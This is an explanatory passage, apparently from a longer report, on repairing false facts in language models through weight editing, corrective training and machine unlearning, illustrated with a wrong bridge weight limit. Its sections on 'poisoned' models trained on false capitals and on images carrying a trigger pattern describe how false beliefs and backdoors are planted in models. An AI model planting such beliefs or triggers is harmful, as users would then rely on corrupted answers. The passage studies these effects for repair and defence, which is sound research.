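Even a well-planned restart clears only the context, so saved memories, sent emails and the route plan stay as they were. If the planner uploads the route plan to the new chat, or an AI agent opens it during the next job, the 40 returns to the context. It now appears in what looks like a finished company document, without the apology that followed it in the old chat. The planner therefore needs to correct the file before asking the model to work from it again.

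## What do model editing and corrective training repair?

If the figure of 40 tonnes came from the model's weights, only the developer can correct it there, either by editing selected weights or by training the model further on text that gives the right limit. Both methods usually correct the answer to the question the developer had in mind. But an edited model often fails to apply the new fact to related questions, such as whether the lorry can cross. In one experiment, corrective training left models unable to use the facts they had just relearned.

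### Stored and improvised falsehoods

An edit works best when the weights contain a false association to replace. To check for one, the developer could ask for the bridge's limit a hundred times in different words. If the model almost always answers 40 tonnes, its weights probably link this bridge to that number, and the falsehood is *stored*. If it answers 40, then 25, then 60, the falsehood is *improvised*, meaning the model has learned what weight limits usually look like and produces a plausible one each time. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may also guess 40 every time if most bridges of that type have that limit.

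An edit can still attach the right limit to a bridge the model knows nothing about, because the network computes internal numbers for any name it reads. But the edit only adds that one fact, and the model will still invent a limit when a planner asks about another unfamiliar bridge. Invented court cases and references are even harder to correct by editing, because the model makes up the name as well as the details, so the developer can't know in advance which name to edit.

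Research on editing has mostly dealt with stored facts. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, compared several editing methods with their own. On one of their two sets of questions, they kept only facts that the model already stated before the edit. Otherwise the test would have measured how well a method inserts new facts. Such tests often replace a true fact with a false one, such as that Apple developed the browser Chrome, which makes it easy to tell that the new answer came from the edit. Correcting an error uses the same calculation to replace a false fact with a true one, but an obscure error may be easier or harder to overwrite than a well-known truth.

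### How an edit changes the weights

Researchers who edit models treat part of the network as a lookup table. Each layer contains a matrix W, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. On this view, the incoming list is a *key* that encodes an entity, such as Chrome, and the outgoing list is a *value* that encodes information about it, such as its developer, Google. To edit the model, researchers change W so that the same key produces a different value.

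ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the earliest methods of this kind, changes a single layer. The researchers first identify a layer that matters for recalling facts. They run the model on several texts that end in "Chrome" and average the keys at the last fragment of the name. To find a new value, they adjust the layer's output until the model continues "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Chrome is a". Finally, they calculate the change to W.

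Write k for the key and v* for the new value. The smallest change that turns one into the other is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here Wk is the old value, so v* − Wk is the new value minus the old one. Multiplying this difference by kᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a *rank-one* matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the key. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of the key, makes the new output exactly v*. The published methods refine this formula to account for other keys.

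Suppose a layer has only two numbers in each list, and W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The bridge's key is (1, 0), so its old value, which stands for 40 tonnes, is also (1, 0). The new value, for 20 tonnes, is (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and multiplying it by the key gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Dividing this by kᵀk, which is 1, and adding the result to W gives the edited matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The bridge's key now gives (0, 1), the value for 20 tonnes. A second bridge, with the key (0, 1), still gives (0, 1) because the dot product of the two keys is 0.

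But most keys overlap. A third bridge, with the key (0.6, 0.8), had the value (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and has the value (0, 1.4) afterwards, although nobody meant to change it. The more a key overlaps with the edited one, the more its value changes.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and tries to limit the side effects. It collects keys for a large number of facts that should stay the same, finds the directions that those keys hardly use, and confines the update to them. The matrix it adds to W is

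Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

K contains the keys of the new edits, R contains the differences between the old and new values, and Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits. P keeps only the part of a key that lies in the unused directions. The identity matrix I limits the size of the update, so the edit only approximates the new value.

If the developer uses this idea to protect the third bridge, without the size restraint, the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The first bridge then gives (0, 1) and the third gives (0.6, 0.8), both correct. But the second bridge, which the plain edit left unchanged, now gives (0.75, 0.25). Two dimensions are too few to edit the first bridge while protecting both of the others. Real layers have thousands of dimensions but also far more facts to protect, and AlphaEdit can protect only what its collected keys represent.

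Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits, in batches of 100, to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. After AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer 97 percent of the time, and 89 percent when they reworded the question. But it kept its correct answers to neighbouring questions only 31 percent of the time. SUIT, which removes from each key whatever many entities have in common, raised this to 74 percent. These scores count an answer only if the model writes it. When the researchers instead checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited one, AlphaEdit scored 73 percent on neighbouring questions. So in many of the cases where the model failed to write the right answer, it still gave that answer a higher probability than the edited one.

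Making the 1,000 edits one at a time did more harm. MEMIT's scores on all three measures fell to zero, which the researchers interpret as the collapse of the model. A developer who fixes each reported error the day it comes in would be editing the model in much the same way.

### Testing the related facts

A reworded question is a fairly easy test of an edit because the answer stays the same. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, RippleEdits, also tests facts that should change as a result of an edit and facts that should not. In the invented example below, an edit teaches the model that the novelist Anna Reed has a brother called Ben. The scores are the shares of correct answers that Park and colleagues report for 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects.

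| Test | What a successful edit looks like | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The model names Anna as Ben's sister | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| Compositionality I | Asked where Anna's brother lives, it names Ben's town | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
| Compositionality II | Asked for the brother of Carl's wife, who is Anna, it names Ben | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
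| Subject aliasing | It names Ben when the question uses Anna's pen name | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| Preservation | Anna's other brother is still her brother | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Relation specificity | Anna's year of birth has not changed | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

Even the better methods got only about a fifth to a quarter of the logical consequences right. The zeros on the second composition test are harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues neither explain them nor name the model they used for this benchmark. The edit may have failed there because it responds to the key the model computes when it reads Anna's name, and a question about Carl's wife never mentions Anna. That would explain low scores, but three methods scored zero while other scores in the table were perfect, which suggests that the choice of questions or the marking also affected the results.

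The logical generalization result is better supported, because another group found almost the same number. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, measured 18.6 percent for MEMIT on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Their example of the failure is a model that is updated with a new American president but still names the previous president's wife as first lady. On subject aliasing, however, MEMIT scored 75.7 percent in their tests and 13.1 percent in Park and colleagues', so individual scores depend a good deal on the set-up.

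The edit does not cause all of the failures. Dong and colleagues point out that many questions also require a second fact, which the model may lack or have wrong. For example, suppose an edit changes which university someone graduated from, and a question asks which city they studied in. If the model has the wrong city for that university, it can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer.

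Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, and checked the facts surrounding each edit. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same. The first figure is well above the scores for logical generalization, probably because it covers a different mix of related facts. AlphaEdit broke the most, 71.2 percent, despite its protections. Facts whose keys lay closer to the edited one broke more often, which is consistent with the small example, though Huang and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

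Even modest scores can overstate how far a correction has spread, especially when the test relies mainly on questions whose answers appear in the edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that 31.9 percent of the answers to the RippleEdits questions appeared word for word in the text of the edit. If the edit is "Anna's brother is Ben", a model can answer many questions about Anna's family just by repeating "Ben". The researchers trained a small Llama model on the new facts in the ordinary way, and its accuracy on questions whose answers were in the edit rose from 11.6 to 76.0 percent. Its accuracy on questions about consequences whose answers were not in the edit fell from 9.2 to 7.8 percent.

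### Building the consequences into the edit

One remedy is to work out what else an edit implies and edit those facts too. Dong and colleagues' software found 3,120 candidate rules in Wikidata, a public database of facts. One such rule is that a person's mother is the wife of the person's father. The software then used the language model to select the rules that hold widely enough to use. When someone edits a fact, the software applies the relevant rules, gets any missing names from the model, and makes all the edits together. This raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama 3 from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. It also lowered the success rate of the original edits from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, which Dong and colleagues attribute to a weakness in how MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject.

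The rules perform some of the functions of the dependency graph in a truth maintenance system. But logic alone may not determine which fact should change. If an edit makes two people siblings but the model has different fathers for them, changing either person's father to match the other's could resolve the conflict. Dong and colleagues record both possibilities and leave the choice to the user.

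A developer can edit consequences one by one for family relations, which are few. But the bridge's weight limit applies to every lorry that might cross it, and a developer can't make a separate edit for each possible weight. The model would have to combine the new limit with the weight in the question, which it may well do when the limit is in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues designed PropMEND to make edits that spread without such a list. In ordinary training, software calculates a small change to the model's weights that makes a new text more likely. PropMEND passes this change through a second network, which modifies it before the software applies it. To train the second network, the researchers edited a model with practice facts, asked it follow-up questions, and adjusted the second network according to the answers. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers should change but did not appear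 in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the unedited model and 12.7 percent for MEMIT. But placing the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4 percent.

Many of those questions concern obscure people a small model has little information about, so Liu and colleagues wrote an easier set. They invented people and companies, linked them to well-known things, and asked, for example, for the currency of the country where Adam Jacobson was born. PropMEND scored 64.0 percent on subjects and kinds of question that had appeared in its training. When both were new, it scored 17.7 percent, while putting the fact in the prompt still scored 51.9 percent.

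This gap remained when the second network was about twenty times as large and trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. PropMEND then reached 98.5 percent on familiar material but 17.8 percent where both the subject and the kind of question were new. It seems to have learned particular inferences very well without learning a general way to make a model draw inferences from a new fact. The models in these experiments had only 1 to 3 billion weights, so larger ones might do better, but the same small model could evidently draw most of the inferences when the fact was in its prompt.

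### Training false capitals into a model

Further training is less targeted than an edit, because it repeats the right fact many times and lets the whole network adapt. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how a falsehood learned in training affects later decisions. They trained one copy of each model, which they call *poisoned*, on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched *clean* copy on the true capitals in the same positions. Slocum and colleagues (2025) had already tested how implanted claims hold up in later tasks and under challenge. Tian and Rizoiu wanted to know whether the answer to a direct question predicts a decision that depends on it.

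They did this with a game called *Guess the Capital*. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital of some country and the false one from the training. A simple program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", naming a different group each time. The model never sees the whole board. Each city has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern best fits the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer can't change the result. The program always follows the same rule, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

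After training with 1,000 false statements per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion weights preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. In the game, they led the program to the false capital on only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than their clean counterparts. The game tolerates errors, so its results understate the influence of the false statements. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favored the false one 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for clean models.

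False training also caused errors with no obvious connection to the planted falsehood. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so in most of the additional errors the model picked some other city. This can happen because a mixture of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the false one, can point to a city that is neither.

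Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, it could still choose the false capital on a board. With half as many false statements, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model, 26 of the 63 boards where the choice switched from the true capital to the false one came from those 15 cases. The model's preference for the true capital had almost disappeared, which a test that records only right or wrong answers can't detect.

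### What corrective training did

Leaving a falsehood out of later training is no substitute for correcting or unlearning it. Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B by training them further on other text, without the false statements, but this did not help. In one set of runs, the number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In the main experiment, the researchers had rotated the capitals among 11 countries and replaced all the true statements about those countries with false ones. After the correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of comparisons. But their average accuracy in the game was 10.8 percent, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. Clean models that went through the same correction scored 88.4 percent.

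Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. But the poisoned models had scored 81 to 94 percent in the game before the correction, which suggests that the false training did little harm there and that they lost the ability during the correction. Additional training alone does not explain the loss, since clean models still did well after the same correction. In each of the three runs, correction lowered the poisoned models' accuracy more than equally long training on other text did. After subtracting the same difference for clean models, the extra loss was between 27 and 72 percentage points.

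The remaining damage looks much more like lost competence than a persisting belief in the false capitals. On 696 of the 825 boards tested, the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question, but the program still picked the wrong city. It picked the false capital on only 25. In the game, the model answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct. When the true and false capitals were in the same group of four, so that believing the false one would not change the answer, its accuracy was still only 39 percent, compared with 86 percent for corrected clean models.

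The result was milder when the researchers had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. Corrected models preferred the true capital 98.8 percent of the time, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. Some clean models also got worse, so it is unclear how much of the drop the false training caused. The correction still left traces of the false capitals. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for clean models that had received the same correction. The corrected models still preferred the true capital, but much less strongly than the clean models did.

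The evidence for the near-total collapse in the game comes from one small model, one type of fact and three runs. The researchers began with nine combinations of model and fact type, but excluded six because the clean models could not play well enough at the start. In two of the remaining three, some clean models also lost the ability during further training, so only the Qwen result on capitals suggests that the earlier false training caused the collapse. The doses of false text were also very high. In the eight-model experiment, false sentences made up about 35 percent of the training text for the two smallest models, far more than one faulty web page would contribute. The game also requires the model to rate "true" against "false" in a fixed format, so the collapse may partly reflect a lost ability to use that format rather than a general loss of decision-making.

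Even so, the experiment shows that asking for the capital is a poor test of a correction. The developer who retrains the bridge model should also ask it whether a 32-tonne lorry can cross, and test it on bridges that the correction didn't cover.

### When the number fades but the story stays

Unlike capitals, which are single facts, real misinformation usually combines a figure with a story about it. Tian and Rizoiu therefore also used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The models trained on the corrected posts had not been trained on the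 false ones, so this experiment did not test repair.

The models trained on the false posts were asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, and 15 of their 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on the corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave the number of people arrested as 13 or 133. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would miss more than half of the false ones.

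The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. When posts said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct count of 24, 58 percent of responses still made the arrest claim. No responses made it when posts gave the wrong count of 183 but described legal charges. The claim came from the wording, so correcting the number in the source would not have removed it.

The false number, 183, also became less common during the original training, without any correction. When asked how many people had been charged, the models trained on the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 by the end. Most of the replies that had given 183 now gave 133. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with two cut-offs, 50 and 100, as a simple stand-in for decisions that depend on the count. The true figure is below both cut-offs and 133 and 183 are above both, so either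 false number leads to the wrong decision. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 as 183 became less common.

The false posts were only partly responsible for those decisions. Models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions, and those trained on the corrected posts ended with 48. None of the models gave the true figure of 24 at the end. The difference between the groups is evidence that the false posts led to more errors, but these small models were unreliable about the count whatever text they were trained on.

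Supplying the facts in the prompt worked better. When the researchers explained the difference between arrests, charges and other legal action, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts. Three of the answers still gave a wrong number of charges. Tian and Rizoiu caution that this does not show that the weights had improved, and a user who asks without that explanation may get the arson story again.

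## What does unlearning remove?

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of text a model has already learned from, whereas corrective training gives it more text to learn from. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy cases, in which a person asks a company to delete known records. It is poorly suited to false outputs because the developer often can't tell which documents caused the error, and sometimes no document did.

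### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines success by the *distribution* of models, meaning which models the process could produce and how likely each one is. A method achieves *exact unlearning* if training with a document and then unlearning it gives the same distribution as training without the document.

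Nobody can confirm unlearning by inspecting a model's weights, because training on the same data can produce different weights and training on different data can produce similar ones. The developer therefore has to rely on the unlearning procedure itself as evidence.

*Approximate unlearning* requires only that the resulting model be similar to one trained without the document. The stricter methods come with a mathematical proof that the two models can differ only by a limited amount. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers designed nearly all of these stricter methods for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" or "dog", and the methods don't transfer directly to models that generate text. Many methods for language models have no such proof, so their developers test the models' outputs instead.

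### Retraining only part of a model

Retraining from scratch without the document achieves exact unlearning but takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce that computation. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. Since each document influences only one model, the developer can remove a document's influence by retraining that model alone.

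Suppose a developer divides a million documents at random among 20 shards of 50,000. Forgetting one document means retraining on the other 49,999 in its shard, about a twentieth of the full work. If the developer forgets K documents at once, the expected number to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

where N is the number of documents and S the number of shards. The term (1 − 1/S)ᴷ is the chance that a given shard contains none of the K documents and can stay as it is. For 10 documents the formula gives about 401,000, and for 60 it gives about 954,000, which is nearly the whole collection. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings run out at about three deletions per shard.

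The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) mentions that a 2023 competition counted a method as efficient if it took less than 20 percent of the work of retraining. In this example, forgetting four documents would meet that standard and forgetting five would not. Removing a false bridge limit that 60 web pages repeat would therefore take almost as much work with SISA as without it. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data people are most likely to want deleted, but a developer can't group false claims before knowing which ones are false.

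Slicing reduces retraining a little further by feeding each shard to its model in stages and saving the weights before each stage. Retraining can then start from the last weights saved before training on the document. For a single deletion, this reduces the work by at most a third on average.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the right label was among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, because each small model was trained on too few examples of each category. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data narrowed this kind of accuracy gap. But that would not help if the false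 claim was in the public data, since sharding the later data does not isolate the claim.

Developers also have to choose SISA before training begins. Bogen and colleagues say, for example, that nobody can now convert Meta's large model Llama 3 405B to this approach. They add that such methods are very expensive at the scale of generative models.

### Making a false answer less likely

For a model that already exists, researchers more often continue training with a changed objective. Ordinary training lowers a number called the *loss*, which for a language model is

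L(w) = −Σ log p(next word)

Here w stands for the weights, and p is the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next in the text. *Gradient ascent* changes the weights to raise this loss on the *forget set*, the text the model should forget. A variant called GradDiff also protects a *retain set* of other text. It adjusts the weights to lower

J(w) = −L_F(w) + λL_R(w)

where L_F is the loss on the forget set, L_R is the loss on the retain set, and λ controls how strongly the method protects the retained text.

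If the model gives "40" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that word is 0.22. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The loss has no upper limit, so the software can keep lowering J and changing the network long after the model has stopped answering "40". Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues note in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) that gradient ascent can badly damage a model's other abilities. A later method, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with a copy of the original and changes the network less once the unwanted answer has become much less likely than it was in the original. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) explains that SimNPO works without the copy and adjusts for the length of the answer.

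The GradDiff objective does not include the true limit of 20 tonnes unless the developer adds it to the retain set. Suppose the model originally gives the false limit of 40 tonnes a probability of 80 percent, 25 tonnes 10 percent, and 20 and 60 tonnes 5 percent each. If unlearning removes 40 and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, the model answers 25 tonnes 50 percent of the time and 20 and 60 tonnes 25 percent of the time each, so 75 percent of its answers are still wrong.

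*Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) describes the aim of unlearning false outputs as preventing wrong answers rather than guaranteeing right ones, so failing to supply the right answer is not a fault in the method. The developer needs an edit or further training to replace the bridge limit of 40 with 20. AltPO, one method that Gupta and colleagues tested, trains the model towards an alternative answer, but that answer only has to be plausible. A merely plausible answer is harmless for an invented author's birthplace, but a merely plausible bridge limit may be as dangerous as the old one.

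### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues reserve *removal* for taking away the influence of particular training data and use *suppression* for making certain outputs less likely. Methods such as GradDiff change the weights, but they still count as suppression because nobody has shown that the information is gone.

A planner who only wants the right limit may not care whether the developer removed the old association or suppressed it. The difference matters when the developer has to predict how the model will answer questions nobody tested. A suppressed association may still be in the weights and affect other answers. Removal guarantees that the data no longer influences the model, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will say.

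The developer must also decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because the data included people's personal photographs in which he appeared. Its developers could have excluded those photographs too, but widening the definition of what to forget also removes more material that nobody objected to. The developer in the bridge example would face a similar choice about pages that never state the limit but mention that 35-tonne lorries use the bridge.

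Suppression relies on a filter, which has to recognize whatever it blocks. To stop the model from giving the 40-tonne limit for this bridge, the developer must store that limit in another part of the system.

### False outputs with no source document

Even a developer willing to pay for exact unlearning may have no false documents to put in the forget set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead models to make errors even if every training document were correct. In one of its examples, a leading open model was asked for a date and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, which suggests that it was making them up.

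One response is to use the false outputs themselves as the forget set. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) did this with wrong answers to factual questions, without assuming that the answers had appeared in the training data. The model also gave fewer false answers to new questions from the same collection, while its answers to a different collection stayed similar. The researchers had doubted that the method would generalize, because each question concerns a different fact. The result suggests that unlearning changed something about how the model answers that type of question, as well as its answers about individual facts.

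*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) applies the idea to software packages that do not exist, which models sometimes recommend to programmers. The paper points out that standard unlearning assumes a limited forget set, known in advance, whereas the prompts that could produce an invented package are open-ended. Its system searches for such prompts, checks the packages in the model's replies, trains against the invented names, and varies the prompts to find more. This requires a reliable way to check whether a package exists. A developer could do the same for bridges only with a trustworthy register of their limits.

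Two other methods try to trace an error to its source. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares a model's answers with trusted evidence, then tries to find and edit the parts of the network that produced the unsupported passages. The paper cautions that an error due to missing knowledge may need correction rather than unlearning. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces bad behavior back to the training data, and can start from a single example. Its tests used data that someone had deliberately corrupted, so the bad behavior always had a source in the data.

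Like every other correction to the model, these methods leave the planner's route plan as it was.

### Finding only some of the bad data

In other cases the false documents exist, but the developer finds only some of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, named the problem of repairing a model under these conditions *corrective unlearning*. They describe its difficulty by the fraction

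α = number of bad examples found / number of bad examples in the training data

Retraining without the bad examples gives the best result when the developer has found all of them (α = 1). If the developer missed some (α < 1), the retrained model still learns from those.

The researchers tested this on models that sort images into categories. In one experiment, they added a small white pattern to 1 percent of the training images (500 images for the smaller models) and gave those images the wrong label. The models learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. Retraining from scratch brought no improvement when the researchers had identified less than 80 percent of the altered images. A developer who found 350 of the 500 could therefore train a new model and still get the same error.

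One method, selective synaptic dampening, worked when the researchers had identified only 10 percent of the bad images. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known bad images than to the rest of the data. However, it lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. It failed completely in a second experiment, where the researchers had swapped the labels on half the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues think the white pattern in the first experiment strongly affected a few weights, while the confusion between categories was spread over many.

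It is unclear which experiment more closely resembles a false claim in text. The white pattern always came with the wrong label in training, so nothing in the data contradicted it. When some pages give a false bridge limit, others usually give the right one. That is more like the swapped labels, where many cats still had the correct label and retraining helped steadily more as the researchers found more of the errors. Removing half of the pages that give the limit as 40 tonnes might therefore help. But if every page about an obscure bridge copied the same mistake, the few that the developer missed could be enough for the model to learn it again.

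Goel and colleagues also assumed that the bad examples they had found were a random sample of all the bad examples. User complaints are a much less representative sample, since people tend to report errors they notice and are affected by.

A third experiment used medical images with only two possible labels, for tissue with or without cancer that had spread. A method that pushed the model away from the wrong label worked well, even when the researchers knew of few mislabeled images, because moving away from one label meant choosing the other. When there are more options, such as the dozens of limits a bridge could have, forgetting a wrong answer doesn't by itself teach the model the right one.

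### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence on language models comes from TOFU, a 2024 benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and remember the rest. MUSE, also from 2024, is a similar benchmark that uses news articles and books. Because TOFU's authors are invented, researchers know exactly where the model learned each fact. But *PreUnlearn* (2026) describes removing knowledge from a model's original training as closer to real use.

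*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU. In the table, a higher forgetting score means the model shows less knowledge of the forgotten authors, and a utility of 1 means it kept its other abilities.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 |
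| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The model that was never trained on the forgotten authors scores only 0.31, presumably because parts of the answers can be guessed. GradDiff scores far higher, so it leaves a model less able to produce those answers than one that never learned them. Dorna and colleagues count this as a failure, since unusually poor answers can reveal that the developer deleted something. For a false claim it may be an advantage, because nobody needs the model to produce "40 tonnes" as often as a model that never learned the claim. The model also loses a fifth of its utility, which is harder to accept. SimNPO came first overall, but Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

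Gupta and colleagues compared six unlearning methods on a newer 3-billion-weight Llama model. They measured how closely the model's answers about the forgotten authors, after unlearning, resembled those of a model never trained on those authors. Several methods that change the weights scored above 0.91 out of a possible 1. Two that work through the prompt fell to nearly zero as the number of authors to forget increased. The study also found that apparently forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered.

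How much ability a model loses depends on the model and the test. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that most methods left Llama 3.2's question answering close to its original level, while the much older GPT-2-Large deteriorated badly. But general tests can miss serious damage. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers applied the unlearning method RMU to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images and text. The model forgot the target almost perfectly and lost little on the standard utility score, but its response quality on another measure fell by more than 79 percent.

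Unlearning seems especially likely to damage the knowledge needed to answer questions that combine several facts. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that image-and-text models kept less of this knowledge than of the knowledge needed for simple questions. Removing false claims one after another may also do more damage each time. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a series of unlearning requests can make a model less useful or even bring back an influence that an earlier request had removed.

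*OFFSIDE* (2025) comes closest to a developer's situation when correcting a false claim, because it tests the unlearning of misinformation. In one experiment, researchers used five methods, each on a separate copy of an image-and-text model, to make it unlearn false material. They then taught the correct facts to these five copies and to a sixth that had skipped unlearning. All six learned the facts about equally well, with factual scores between 9.19 and 9.26. On the false material, where lower scores are better, the copy that skipped unlearning scored 8.36. Four of the methods scored between 7.87 and 8.49, and only one, at 4.55, did much better. So unlearning first usually added little to teaching the correct facts, at least in this model.

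### Which copies an update reaches

Successful unlearning produces a new set of weights, but the old set still exists until somebody deletes it. If people use the model through the developer's website, the developer can replace the weights on its servers, and every user gets the new version at once, including any damage the unlearning did.

| Copy of the old weights | Who controls it | What has to happen |
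|---|---|---|
| The main hosted model | The developer | The developer replaces it |
| An older version still on offer | The developer | The developer updates or withdraws it separately |
| Weights saved during training | The developer | The developer avoids building the next model from them |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever downloaded them | That person installs the new version |
| A modified model built from a download | Whoever modified it | That person rebuilds it or repeats the unlearning |

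Business customers often stay on an older version (the second row) because they have tested their own software with it, so the same company may give one customer the right limit and another the wrong one.

Downloads quickly spread copies of models, even ones that few people outside research would want. Dorna and colleagues published more than 450 models for testing unlearning methods, and people downloaded them over 20,000 times. Some of these models contain information about TOFU's invented authors, and others have supposedly had it removed.

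Modified copies are even harder to correct. People train downloaded models further for their own tasks or compress them to run on cheaper machines. If the model's developer releases corrected weights, anyone who modified the old ones must either repeat their changes on the new weights or run the unlearning on their modified model, which it wasn't designed for. If the planner's firm runs a modified copy on its own server, the planner will probably keep getting 40 tonnes for the bridge until someone at the firm does one or the other.

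## Do people stop relying on a false answer once it is corrected?

Even if every copy of the model now gave the limit as 20 tonnes, the planner might still rely on 40. The planner may never hear of the correction, or may not believe it. The planner may also accept that the limit is 20 but still reason from the old figure, for instance by quoting a customer a price for 32-tonne loads that assumes the short route over the bridge. Psychologists call this last case the *continued influence effect*. A better-written correction might help a planner who doubts it or forgets to apply it, but not one who never sees it.

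### Readers who never hear of the correction

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells, supposedly tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of them, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the other half it was the reverse. Some participants also saw an AI system's recommendation for each sample, which was always wrong when 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent light, and right otherwise.

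In one experiment, with 199 people recruited online, participants who had the AI's help misjudged 35 percent of these 40/60 samples, compared with 6 percent for those working alone. After the help stopped, they still misjudged 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for the others. In the next experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who began with it misjudged 37 percent with its help and 33 percent afterwards. Those who began alone misjudged 7 percent, then 37 percent once they had the AI's help, so practising alone first did not protect them.

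The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. People who had begun with the AI put an average of 3.72 out of 5 of these samples in the category its errors favoured, compared with 2.65 for people who had begun alone.

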